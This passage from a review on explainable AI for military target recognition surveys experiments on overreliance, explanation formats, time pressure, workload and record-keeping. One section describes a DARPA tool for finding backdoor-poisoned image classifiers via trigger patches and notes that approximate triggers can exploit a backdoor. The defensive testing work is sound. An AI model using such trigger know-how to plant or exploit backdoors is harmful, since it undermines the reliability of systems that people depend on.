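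Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in testing. They switched about as often for an algorithm (6.5%) as for a person (6.1%). The public's switching hardly varied with the adviser's testing or type. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to testing as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier's false claim of extensive testing would presumably have swayed them too.

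Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets more resistant to wrong advice. Their experiment can't confirm this because it didn't assign the training at random. In their model, knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The groups also took the test three years apart, and fewer people had used AI tools when the public took it. Horowitz, one of the researchers, calls the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now" in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

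The experiment varied the source of the advice and the claims about its testing, and compared groups with different training. It did not compare explanations, so it can't show whether a heat map or a written reason would have changed how often cadets followed wrong advice.

### Experiments that varied the explanation

Written reasons persuaded people in an experiment on judging innovations. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 entries in a global health competition. Evaluators worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Evaluators who saw a rationale followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. The effects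 were similar for experts and non-experts.

Following the AI more often would improve decisions if its advice were better than the evaluators' own judgement. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues report that both kinds of AI help led to better screening than working alone, but that rationales increased compliance without further improving quality. They also found signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the consultancy Okoone, the benchmark was the judgement of four experts, so a wrong decision was one that those experts disagreed with.

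GPT-4 wrote the rationales, and Lane and colleagues warn that they are plausible justifications, not an account of how the model reached its answer. The same caution applies to a vision-language model's written reasons for a label.

An experiment on car prices provides weaker evidence than its summary suggests. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing the AI's, and about half of them also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered the input data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, each person changed one right answer to a wrong one and corrected 0.6 wrong answers, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

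Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage overreliance. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those who did adopted more of its wrong answers. But seeing explanations correlated only weakly (0.105) with adopting wrong answers. That amounts to about 0.3 more wrong answers adopted per person over the 12 cars, and a correlation this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time in a sample of 200. Participants also gave their opinions of the AI after the task, so some may have called it competent to justify having followed it.

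*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a DARPA-funded study of battlefield-style medical triage, measured only stated trust. In it, 263 civilians without medical training chose which casualty to treat and then rated their trust in an AI that had faced a similar choice. Agreeing with the AI raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%. Having no explanation lowered the odds by 36%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

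Smith and colleagues write that explanations had the most effect when people already agreed with the AI. In their data, the effect was slightly larger when people didn't already agree, though that difference could be due to chance. None of the choices had a right answer, so the study can't show whether any of the trust was deserved.

Other researchers have tested explanations that are themselves wrong. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) reports that imperfect explanations affected how much 136 participants relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes two related experiments. In one, people identified birds with the help of an AI, and explanations that did not match the picture made them less accurate, especially non-experts. In the other, people classified styles of architecture, and incorrect written explanations also made them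 worse at the task when they later worked without the AI.

The second result matters for military training. If a trainee repeatedly reads that a vehicle is a T72 because of a feature that T72s don't have, the trainee may keep looking for that feature when working without the software.

Wider research on automation bias shows a similar pattern. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users, but are often not enough to improve accuracy or prevent automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. The review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish many of their user studies.

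In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), heat maps on mammograms helped radiologists when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, apparently because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who did not test explanations, found that wrong AI scores cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82% to 46% and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 80% to 20%. Expertise reduced the harm but did not prevent it. Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than noticing false alarms. A missed target usually comes without an explanation.

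### Easy and hard decisions

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance only when people could easily have made the decision themselves. The researchers asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from a list of five. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw which words had influenced it most. The AI was right on 14 of the 19 biographies each participant judged with its help.

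The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI help:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8,

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. If everyone agrees, difficulty is 0, and if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions, it is 1. The biographies on which the AI was wrong ranged from 0.10, where about 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

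On the easiest biographies, people who saw explanations accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones, people who saw explanations accepted slightly more wrong answers. The change with difficulty was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), and the matching pattern in accuracy was not significant. Even on easy biographies with explanations, people accepted more wrong answers than they would have chosen on their own.

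These results seem to conflict with DARPA's finding that explanations help only when a task is hard enough. The likely reason is that tasks can be hard in different ways. A large maze takes effort to solve, but a route drawn by the AI is easy to check. A biography that fits both a professor and a psychologist stays ambiguous however long someone studies it, even if the AI highlights words in it. Telling two armoured vehicles apart in a radar image is often hard because the image is ambiguous, so a heat map probably won't help an operator notice a wrong label. The soldiers who tested a threat display also seemed to trust its estimate more when they couldn't see the target well.

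### Why people follow a wrong explanation

One theory is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. The best evidence comes from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw highlighting, a bar chart or text showing which facts had most influenced the AI's prediction.

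All three formats contained the same kind of information, but they were not equally persuasive. When the AI disagreed with a participant, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation, and bar charts by 4.9. Highlighting had no significant effect. Among people without experience of AI, those who read text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%.

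Another theory is that people barely read explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those tested missed it. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. However, the instruction was in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the answer the AI suggested. People took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them, which is a reasonable way to divide their attention.

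The formats people spent longest on also changed the most minds, so careless reading can't be the whole problem. What people can check probably matters too. In Lane and colleagues' experiment, evaluators who engaged more with the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale to read.

The experiments themselves may also cause some of the overreliance, because participants get tired or complacent during long series of similar tasks. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* by giving 47 people 50 biographies to classify, either in one session or in ten short ones. Overreliance generally rose as the series went on. In the single-session groups, the fitted share of people accepting the AI's wrong answer rose from about 47% in the first five biographies to 60% in the last five.

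People in the short-session groups relied on wrong answers slightly more, although shorter sessions should have helped if fatigue were the cause. But they also complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome, and the result is inconclusive. Long series of tasks can be realistic, because an imagery analyst may check similar detections for a whole shift. If complacency does build up over 50 tasks, it could be a problem for that analyst, but less so for an officer who reviews a few targets a day.

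### Deciding before seeing the advice

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which participants had to decide first, wait for the AI's advice, or request it. Compared with showing explanations alone, these three methods reduced overreliance when the AI was wrong, and participants did about as well when it was right. But participants found the methods more demanding, and they trusted and preferred explanations alone. If a military chose between displays by asking operators which they liked, it would probably reject the more effective design.

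Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people stubborn. In a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first, although its wrong answers then influenced them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes stuck to their original diagnosis, or became complacent after the AI agreed with them.

In Spillner and colleagues' study, all participants decided on an answer before seeing the AI's. They still switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong, and in only 48% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right in 73% of cases.

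If the AI were better, people would lose more accuracy by refusing to switch to its answers. Suppose the AI were right 90% of the time, its errors were unrelated to people's own, and people switched at the same rates. The AI would be right and the person wrong in about 31 of every 100 decisions, and the person would refuse to switch in roughly 16 of those. Final accuracy would be about 78%, compared with 90% for accepting every AI answer. People would probably switch more often if they knew the AI was that reliable, but operators in unfamiliar terrain may not know how reliable their classifier is.

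The West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice, which may partly explain why they followed so little of the wrong advice. Operators can't do this if their display labels vehicles as soon as they appear. Hiding the label until the operator has answered would take extra time, so it may suit the review of a planned target better than the response to an immediate threat.

Warnings are a less intrusive option. According to Romeo and Conti, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people choosing job candidates checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make mistakes, and that thorough checking improved their decisions. Stressing their personal responsibility did not significantly affect how much they checked, even though Matschak and colleagues link overreliance to people shifting responsibility onto the AI. For target recognition, a useful warning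 might be that the classifier has never been tested on this kind of terrain. The cadets' response to claims about testing suggests that operators would take notice of such a warning.

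## What do explanations cost in time and workload?

A computer needs time to produce an explanation, and a person needs time to read it. The fastest methods now draw a heat map in a fraction of a second, so reading usually takes longer. Time limits make people work faster but also tend to make them worse at telling good advice from bad, with or without an explanation.

### How long the computer takes

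The delay depends mostly on how many times the method has to run the network. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) timed four methods on DETR, a transformer that draws boxes around objects in photographs. Their own method reuses attention weights the detector has already calculated, so it needs no extra runs. D-RISE is a version of RISE for detectors, and VPS searches for the few regions that matter most to a detection. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives times for labelling aerial or satellite images.

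| Method | What it explained | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in attention | One object found by DETR | 0.05 s |
| Grad-CAM | One object found by DETR | 0.16 s |
| D-RISE | One object found by DETR | 21 s |
| VPS | One object found by DETR | 61 s |
| Grad-CAM | Labels for an overhead image | 0.12 s |
| DeepLIFT | Labels for an overhead image | 0.26 s |
| LIME | Labels for an overhead image | 28.6 s |

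An analyst with three minutes to review a target, as in the Airwars story, would not notice the wait for Grad-CAM but would spend a third of that time waiting for VPS.

Better hardware helps, but methods that hide parts of the image remain slow. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which introduced D-RISE, reports about 70 seconds per image on one detector and 170 on another, with 5,000 masks. One set of masked runs covers every object in the image, so a crowded scene takes no longer than a sparse one. A detector just fast enough for video at 35 frames a second would still need about 143 seconds to process 5,000 masked copies one after another, and a truck travelling at 50 km/h would cover about two kilometres in that time.

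*BSED* (2023) describes a method that uses Shapley values to explain a detector's output. An explanation took 174 seconds, compared with 47 for D-RISE. The paper argues that users in safety-critical work may prefer a more accurate map to a quick one. That may be true of testers, but an operator watching live video will probably get the fastest map, which may not be the most faithful. Xiang and colleagues point out that plain attention maps often fail to show what a decision was based on, although they report that their way of combining the maps does about as well as slower methods on standard tests.

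### Explaining only when someone needs it

A system can keep detecting objects while it computes explanations. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) describes an augmented-reality headset that sends its camera images to a desktop computer, which detects objects with YOLO, a family of fast detectors. The computer produces four heat maps a second in parallel with the display, so the picture in the headset doesn't freeze.

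An explanation can lag behind the scene. In *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026), a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, takes 65 milliseconds to detect objects in each frame with an accelerator chip. A language model on the same device takes about 43 seconds to write an alert, and the detector processes about 660 more frames in that time. The alert describes what the camera saw, not why the detector gave its answer, but a written explanation would presumably take about as long on similar hardware.

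Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, apply the same idea to military targets. Their system, Digital Shield, looks for 12 classes of object in aerial images, including tanks, warships, soldiers and civilian vehicles. Detection runs continuously at 35 frames a second on a powerful graphics processor. The software calculates a SHAP explanation only in three cases:

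- the object belongs to a high-priority class, such as a tank, an artillery piece or an aircraft
- the detector's confidence is in an uncertain range, for example 0.4 to 0.6
- the operator asks for an explanation

This is a sensible design, but Al-Omari and colleagues haven't shown that it saves operators time. They call SHAP suitable for real-time use but don't report how long it takes to compute, and they leave tests with operators to future work. The choice of triggers also matters. A tank that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 350 frames, so the software would need to recognise it as the same tank to avoid explaining it repeatedly. With the example settings, a bus labelled "military truck" with 90% confidence would not trigger an explanation unless the operator already had doubts.

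### How long people take to read

Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student drop-outs also gives some idea of reading time. People took an estimated 1.9 times as long to make their final decision with highlighting as with the AI's answer alone, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. Across all conditions, including the one without explanations, the median final decision took 5.9 seconds. The average was 13.2 seconds because a few people took several minutes.

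People who read for longer did not give more accurate answers. Those who decided within two seconds of seeing the AI's suggestion were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The slower decisions were probably harder, so the gap doesn't show that reading did harm, and a display can't be judged by how long people look at it.

Reading a short explanation could plausibly take eight seconds, 50 times as long as Grad-CAM took to explain an object in the DETR test. A faster processor would therefore hardly reduce the total time. The mine hunters who were slower with heat maps had the same problem, since they had to interpret the map as well as the sonar image.

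### Logic puzzles against the clock

Time pressure can change which form of help works best. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules. The best medicine scored 1, a workable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a reason, an intermediate symptom that people could check against the rules.

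In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw the advice together with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice. Half of the groups saw a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Overreliance here means the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

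| Help | Score, no timer | Time | Overreliance | Score, timer | Time | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 s | – | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 76 s | 50% | 0.73 | 54 s | 44% |

When the puzzles were timed, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than people who answered before seeing it, with no significant difference in score. The order made little difference without timers. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice first balances speed and accuracy better under time pressure.

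That conclusion depends on how serious a mistake is. At these average speeds, people with timers would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first and 22 if they answered first. Seeing the advice first would earn them roughly 22 points instead of 17, but they would also follow about seven bad recommendations instead of four. The extra points are worth the extra mistakes in logic puzzles, but probably not when following a bad recommendation means attacking a civilian vehicle.

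The best timing also depended on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied, then compared the results of those who got the mixture of help under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the more overreliant group scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The less overreliant group scored about the same either way and was faster with the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so the 15-point gain needs to be replicated. Overreliance in the first half of the session predicted overreliance in the second half, while personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. A military could therefore measure each operator's overreliance in training and set the timing of the advice to match.

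An earlier experiment with 159 people suggests that hurrying can become a habit. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and once they had worked against a timer, they kept working quickly in the blocks without one.

Everyone who got a recommendation in these experiments also got an explanation for it, so the results can't separate the explanation's effect on time and workload from the effect of the recommendation itself.

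### Fake reviews with a 30-second limit

Haduong and Smith (2025), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did include a group without explanations. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only about 55% of the time. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Of the other two groups, one also saw words highlighted by LIME and the other saw a short written reason. ChatGPT generated each reason to support a label it was given, so it could have supported the opposite label equally well. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews.

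Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In one, each correct answer earned a $0.50 bonus. Another added a penalty of $0.80 for each wrong answer. In the third, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it was given within 30 seconds. Haduong and Smith measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

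Without added pressure, written reasons improved both measures compared with no explanation. The time limit significantly reduced both measures for people reading these reasons, removing much of the advantage. LIME's highlighting made people less likely to accept correct advice when there was no added pressure. The threat of losing money partly reversed this effect, but the time limit made both measures worse.

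Hurried participants accepted more of the AI's wrong answers and fewer of its right ones, so they had become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith suggest that they relied more heavily on the AI, as one participant reported doing. That can't be the whole explanation, because heavier reliance alone would have led them to accept more right answers too.

Participants took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit and about 20 seconds with one, leaving a third of the allowed time unused on average. Simply having a limit seems to have made them hurry. The threat of a penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer but hardly changed their overall accuracy.

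Across all conditions, accuracy was still higher with written reasons than with highlighting or no explanation. In the paper's regression model, however, explanations were associated with slightly lower accuracy, so the advantage is uncertain.

### Searching a crowded picture

A picture search is closer to an imagery analyst's work. In the master's thesis *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) gave 239 people *Where's Waldo?* puzzles and an AI's suggestion about whether Waldo was in the picture. Sixty people saw only the suggestion, 60 also saw the AI's confidence, 60 also saw mock-up LIME markings, and 59 also saw both. Half of each person's decisions had a time limit.

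The time limit made people less accurate, less confident and more likely to follow the AI. Unlike the heat maps in the mine-hunting trial, the markings made people faster, probably because a mark on a crowded picture shows a searcher where to look first. But people with markings were no more accurate than people without them. They followed the AI more often, mainly when it correctly found Waldo and when it wrongly reported that he was absent.

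The second case is the worrying one for target recognition. People seem to have treated a marked region as a reason to stop searching, even though it doesn't rule out objects elsewhere in the picture. An analyst who did the same could miss a launcher, or a civilian beside one.

### Choosing landing zones and separating aircraft

A small Dutch experiment on choosing helicopter landing zones compared four levels of interface, each offering more than the last. Participants were slowest with the second level and more accurate with the richer, interactive ones. There were only eight participants, none of them a professional planner, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The levels differed in how much participants could interact with the software as well as in how much it explained, so the better choices may have come from being able to try things out. The slow times at the second level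 are weak evidence that a little extra information can slow people down without giving them much they can do with it.

Air traffic controllers work under pressure closer to that of military operators. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experts, who averaged 15 years' experience, and 10 students near the end of their training. Software proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the proposed change. The other added a heat map of the alternatives the software had explored, with safe paths in green and dangerous ones in red. The heat map shows what would happen on other courses, unlike a saliency map, which shows the inputs the software relied on.

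The researchers estimated workload from electrical activity at the scalp:

workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity at the back

Theta waves tend to increase with mental effort and alpha waves tend to decrease, so a higher theta-to-alpha ratio suggests greater effort. The ratio was lower with the heat map for both experts and students (p = 0.034), but the display accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation. Participants were also somewhat more willing to use the software with the heat map (p = 0.048), but did not expect it to improve their work more than the plain display would.

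In interviews, the experts nevertheless preferred the plain display. They said it led to faster solutions, and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide important information. These opinions don't necessarily conflict with the brain measurements, since a display can be easy to follow and still slow people down or hide information. Cartocci and colleagues didn't measure the speed or quality of decisions, so the lower effort is hard to interpret. It could mean that the heat map made the solution easier to check, or that people checked it less.

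*Beyond the Black Box*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Management Science*, offers one account of why results on workload differ. It models a person with limited attention who receives imperfect advice. In the model, a small amount of explanation reduces mental effort without changing decisions. A larger amount improves accuracy by reducing overreliance, but it also increases underreliance. It can add to the person's effort when they are short of time, the task is complex and they doubt the machine, because they then have reason to examine the explanation but little capacity to do so. An analyst hurrying to check a doubtful radar label would be in this position. The model's predictions are mathematical results, and the experiments with time limits did not test them directly.

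### A budget of 30 minutes

An invented example shows how quickly reading time adds up. An analyst has 30 minutes to review 60 labelled images, or 30 seconds each. The classifier is right 90% of the time, so six labels are wrong. The analyst catches half of the wrong labels on the images they review and, for simplicity, never rejects a correct one. Images they don't reach keep the classifier's label.

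If every image comes with an explanation that takes eight seconds to read, each review takes 38 seconds:

1,800 / 38 ≈ 47 images

The analyst no longer reaches 13 of the 60 images. On average those contain 1.3 wrong labels, of which the analyst would have caught about 0.6. The explanations therefore have to expose at least 0.6 extra errors per session, or about two in every three sessions, just to make up for the lost time. Put another way, the share of errors the analyst catches on reviewed images has to rise from 50% to

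50% × 38/30 ≈ 63%.

This threshold depends on the analyst's skill. An analyst who already catches more than 79% of errors could not make up for the lost time even if the explanations helped them catch all the rest. The classifier's accuracy doesn't affect the threshold, because errors are equally common among the images the analyst reviews and those they don't get to.

If the rules require a person to approve every label, the loss is much greater, because the 13 unreviewed images are unusable and correct decisions fall from 57 to 47 at best. The analyst could instead look at each image for only 22 seconds and spend eight reading the explanation. That works if the explanation saves at least eight seconds of looking, as markings on a crowded picture might, but not if the analyst has to study the image just as long to make sense of the heat map.

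Suppose the software explains only the 12 images on which the classifier is least certain. Reading the explanations takes 96 seconds if the analyst reaches all 12, and the analyst gets through about 57 images. The number of errors caught depends on how many of the six errors are among those 12. The table shows the average number caught when the images are in random order and explanations raise the analyst's success rate on explained images from 50% to 60% or 75%.

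| Images explained | Images reviewed | Errors caught at 60% | Errors caught at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| All | 47 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 12 uncertain ones, with 4 errors | 57 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 12 uncertain ones, with 1 error | 57 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Explaining only uncertain cases is the best choice in both columns if most errors occur in those cases. If most errors occur in high-confidence cases, this approach gains almost nothing, and explaining every case is better when the explanations are good enough.

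Showing explanations only when the classifier is uncertain can miss errors made with high confidence. Wijeratne and colleagues' classifier mistook a BTR70 for a BMP2 with 46% confidence, which is low enough to trigger an explanation under Digital Shield's example settings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues altered photographs that were then mislabelled with an average confidence of at least 98%, which is too high to trigger one. Before relying on an uncertainty trigger, a tester should therefore count how many of the classifier's errors would prompt an explanation, using images from terrain that the classifier has not seen.

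## Are explanations more useful before and after an operation than during it?

Explanations are probably most useful before an operation, because testers have time to check whether an explanation is true and can have the classifier repaired if the explanation reveals a fault. Investigators also have time afterwards, but they depend on records made during the operation. During the operation, operators can use an explanation only if it gives them something they can check quickly. No published experiment seems to have given the same explanations to testers, operators and investigators, so this ranking is based on separate studies and on what each job involves.

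| | Tester, before fielding | Operator, during an engagement | Investigator, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What does the classifier rely on, and where will it fail? | Is this label right? | Why did the classifier give this label, and why did people accept it? |
| Time | Days or months | Seconds or minutes | Weeks or months |
| Cost of a false explanation | Wasted work, or a fault that enters service | A wrongful attack or a missed threat | The wrong repair, or blame for the wrong person |
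| Suitable methods | Saliency maps over many images, faithfulness tests, searches for hidden triggers | Named parts, reference images, warnings about untested conditions | Rerunning the classifier, editing the original image, tracing influential training images |

### Finding faults before the classifier enters service

The best evidence that explanations help testers comes from a tool for finding classifiers that have been poisoned with a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because their images don't contain its trigger, such as a small coloured patch.

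Carnegie Mellon University developed the tool under DARPA's XAI program, in collaboration with TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on such backdoors. The software alters images until the classifier mislabels them. If the classifier is poisoned, the alterations can resemble the trigger. The user selects a suspicious colour or patch, adds it to other images and checks whether their labels change too.

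According to Turek's slides, a person using this tool did better than the automated systems available in September 2020. The slides give no scores and don't compare people with and without the tool, so some of the advantage may have come from human judgement alone. Automated systems have probably improved since then. Turek recommends using them to pick out suspicious classifiers and leaving the final decision to a person.

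The research also showed that an approximate version of the trigger works, so people other than the original attacker could exploit the same backdoor. A military that finds a backdoor therefore can't assume it is safe just because the trigger is secret.

In an invented example, a tester checks whether a classifier has been poisoned by pasting a suspicious patch onto 200 images of missile launchers, and the classifier labels 180 of them "cargo truck". A random patch of the same size and brightness causes that error in only six. The particular patch clearly matters, but a carefully designed patch can also fool a classifier that nobody has poisoned, so the tester should repeat the search for such patches on a classifier trained on trusted data. If that search finds equally effective patches, the result is no longer good evidence of poisoning, although both classifiers are easy to fool.

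Testers can also use XAITK, the toolkit that came out of the DARPA program. Its saliency package separates altering the image from scoring the result, so a tester can change how the software hides pixels and see whether the map changes. In the comparison of two drone-image detectors described earlier, the maps also suggested that one detector relied more than the other on cars' side mirrors. A tester could check this by blanking out the mirrors and counting the cars each detector still finds, a test that Hu and colleagues don't report doing.

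Their second example is more relevant to telling similar vehicles apart. It is software that finds the differences between two people who look alike on surveillance video. The software trains a small classifier to separate images of the two people, using features from existing recognition models. It then hides parts of each image to find which parts the classifier relies on. The resulting maps highlighted details such as shirts and shoes.

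A tester could do the same with T72s and BMP2s. The map would show which details distinguish the two vehicles, which an ordinary saliency map may not. But it would explain only the small classifier, so the tester would still have to confirm that the main classifier uses the same details. Neither example includes a measurement of whether testers find more faults with XAITK than without it, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the backdoor tool.

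### Do operators need reasons or familiarity?

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (*Ethics and Information Technology*) that explanations mainly help engineers. In Wood's view, operators need a system they have trained with closely and whose behaviour they can predict.

Part of the argument is that nobody reads an unsupervised weapon's explanations during a mission, and that explanations prepared beforehand could never cover every angle, temperature and kind of lighting. If a person supervises the system, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused an error, while a complete one may take too long to read and require an engineer's training.

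Wood compares an AI system to a combat dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind but learns when it will behave normally and when it won't. An animal psychologist may know more about dogs in general but be worse at predicting this one. Wood therefore wants each system, or small group of linked systems, to have a dedicated handler, and worries that explanations will persuade commanders that anyone with general training can replace the handler. Explainability could also become a "check box" that gets a system approved even though nobody can handle it responsibly.

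The mine-hunting trial fits this argument, since heat maps slowed trained operators without improving their accuracy. But Wood relies on analogy and reports no experiments, and the comparison with a dog has limits. An update can replace a classifier overnight, which may make the operator's experience with it out of date. An operator may also never find out what the classifier detected, whereas a dog's owner usually finds out at once what the dog was sniffing at.

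Predictability is also hardest to achieve in unfamiliar conditions. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) objects that trained systems don't behave in reliably predictable ways outside the conditions of their training. Shaya's network is an extreme example, because its accuracy collapsed on new scenes, but a handler who had worked with it only on familiar ones would have had good reason to trust it.

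The case for explanations during an operation is that an operator who gets no reasons can't properly contest a label. If software with a good record labels a truck carrying steel pipes as a missile launcher, an operator who doubts the label has only a personal impression to set against it. If the display adds "long tube on the vehicle's bed", the operator can ask for a camera image of the bed and then give the commander a specific reason for rejecting the label.

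Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the AI software that helps select targets now reaches conclusions faster than anyone can question them or understand its reasoning, so militaries can't keep their present form of oversight and also work at machine speed. Summers wants allied governments, before these systems are fully in place, to redesign oversight and agree which judgements should stay with people.

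Members of Congress heard similar concerns at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists accountability and the loss of meaningful human control among the subjects. Oliverio reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. An operator who can approve a label but has no practical way to dispute it has little control but still carries much of the responsibility.

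This is a good argument for giving operators grounds to disagree, but those grounds don't have to come from inside the network. An image from a second sensor or a warning about untested terrain would be enough. In the first convoy experiment, the reasons that helped people reject wrong suggestions were ones they could check against other messages. Wood seems to be right about heat maps and technical detail, but the argument is much weaker against short reasons that an operator can verify. Wood accepts that explanations might add something once a person and a system work well together.

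### Why the classifier answered and why the person agreed

If a classifier labels a bus "truck" and an operator approves the label, an investigator has to explain both mistakes. Even a perfect explanation of how the classifier's weights and the image produced the label would not explain why the operator approved it. That decision depends on what the screen showed, how long the operator looked at it, what training and warnings they had received, and what else they were doing.

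The downing of the Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes shows how hard it can be to establish why a crew made a mistake. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a case of the crew relying too little on the system, while Wood cites earlier work that blames "overconfidence in the abilities of the system" and a poor interface. The US Navy's 1988 investigation had data recorded by the ship's combat system, which showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The recording couldn't show why they believed it was descending.

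A log can also make a review look more thorough than it was. In Airwars' fictional story, the software logs each piece of evidence behind a man's threat score. The analyst runs short of time, skips some of it and confirms the score. An investigator who saw only the list of evidence might conclude that the analyst had considered all of it. The log should include which items the analyst opened and for how long, although opening an item doesn't prove that the analyst read it.

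### What the system has to record

To explain a single label months later, an investigator needs at least:

- the exact image that the classifier received, after any cropping or resizing, and the original sensor file
- the versions of the classifier and the explanation software, including the classifier's weights
- the settings, such as the confidence threshold and what replaced hidden pixels
- the random seed, which is the number from which software generates its random masks or noise
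- a copy of the screen as the operator saw it, with the times of the operator's actions

Much of this takes little storage. A 128 × 128 radar image with one byte per pixel takes about 16 kilobytes, so a million of them take about 16 gigabytes. The 134 million weights of Bauer and colleagues' largest network take about 540 megabytes at four bytes each, and the military needs to save them only once per version. Full sensor images and screen recordings are much larger, so it may be practical to keep them only for labels that people acted on.

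Hu and colleagues note that the US Department of Defense has adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that systems should be traceable. Traceability is hard to achieve without records like these, because an investigator with only the label and the time can't reconstruct the classifier's answer or the operator's view of it.

### Why a map made later may differ

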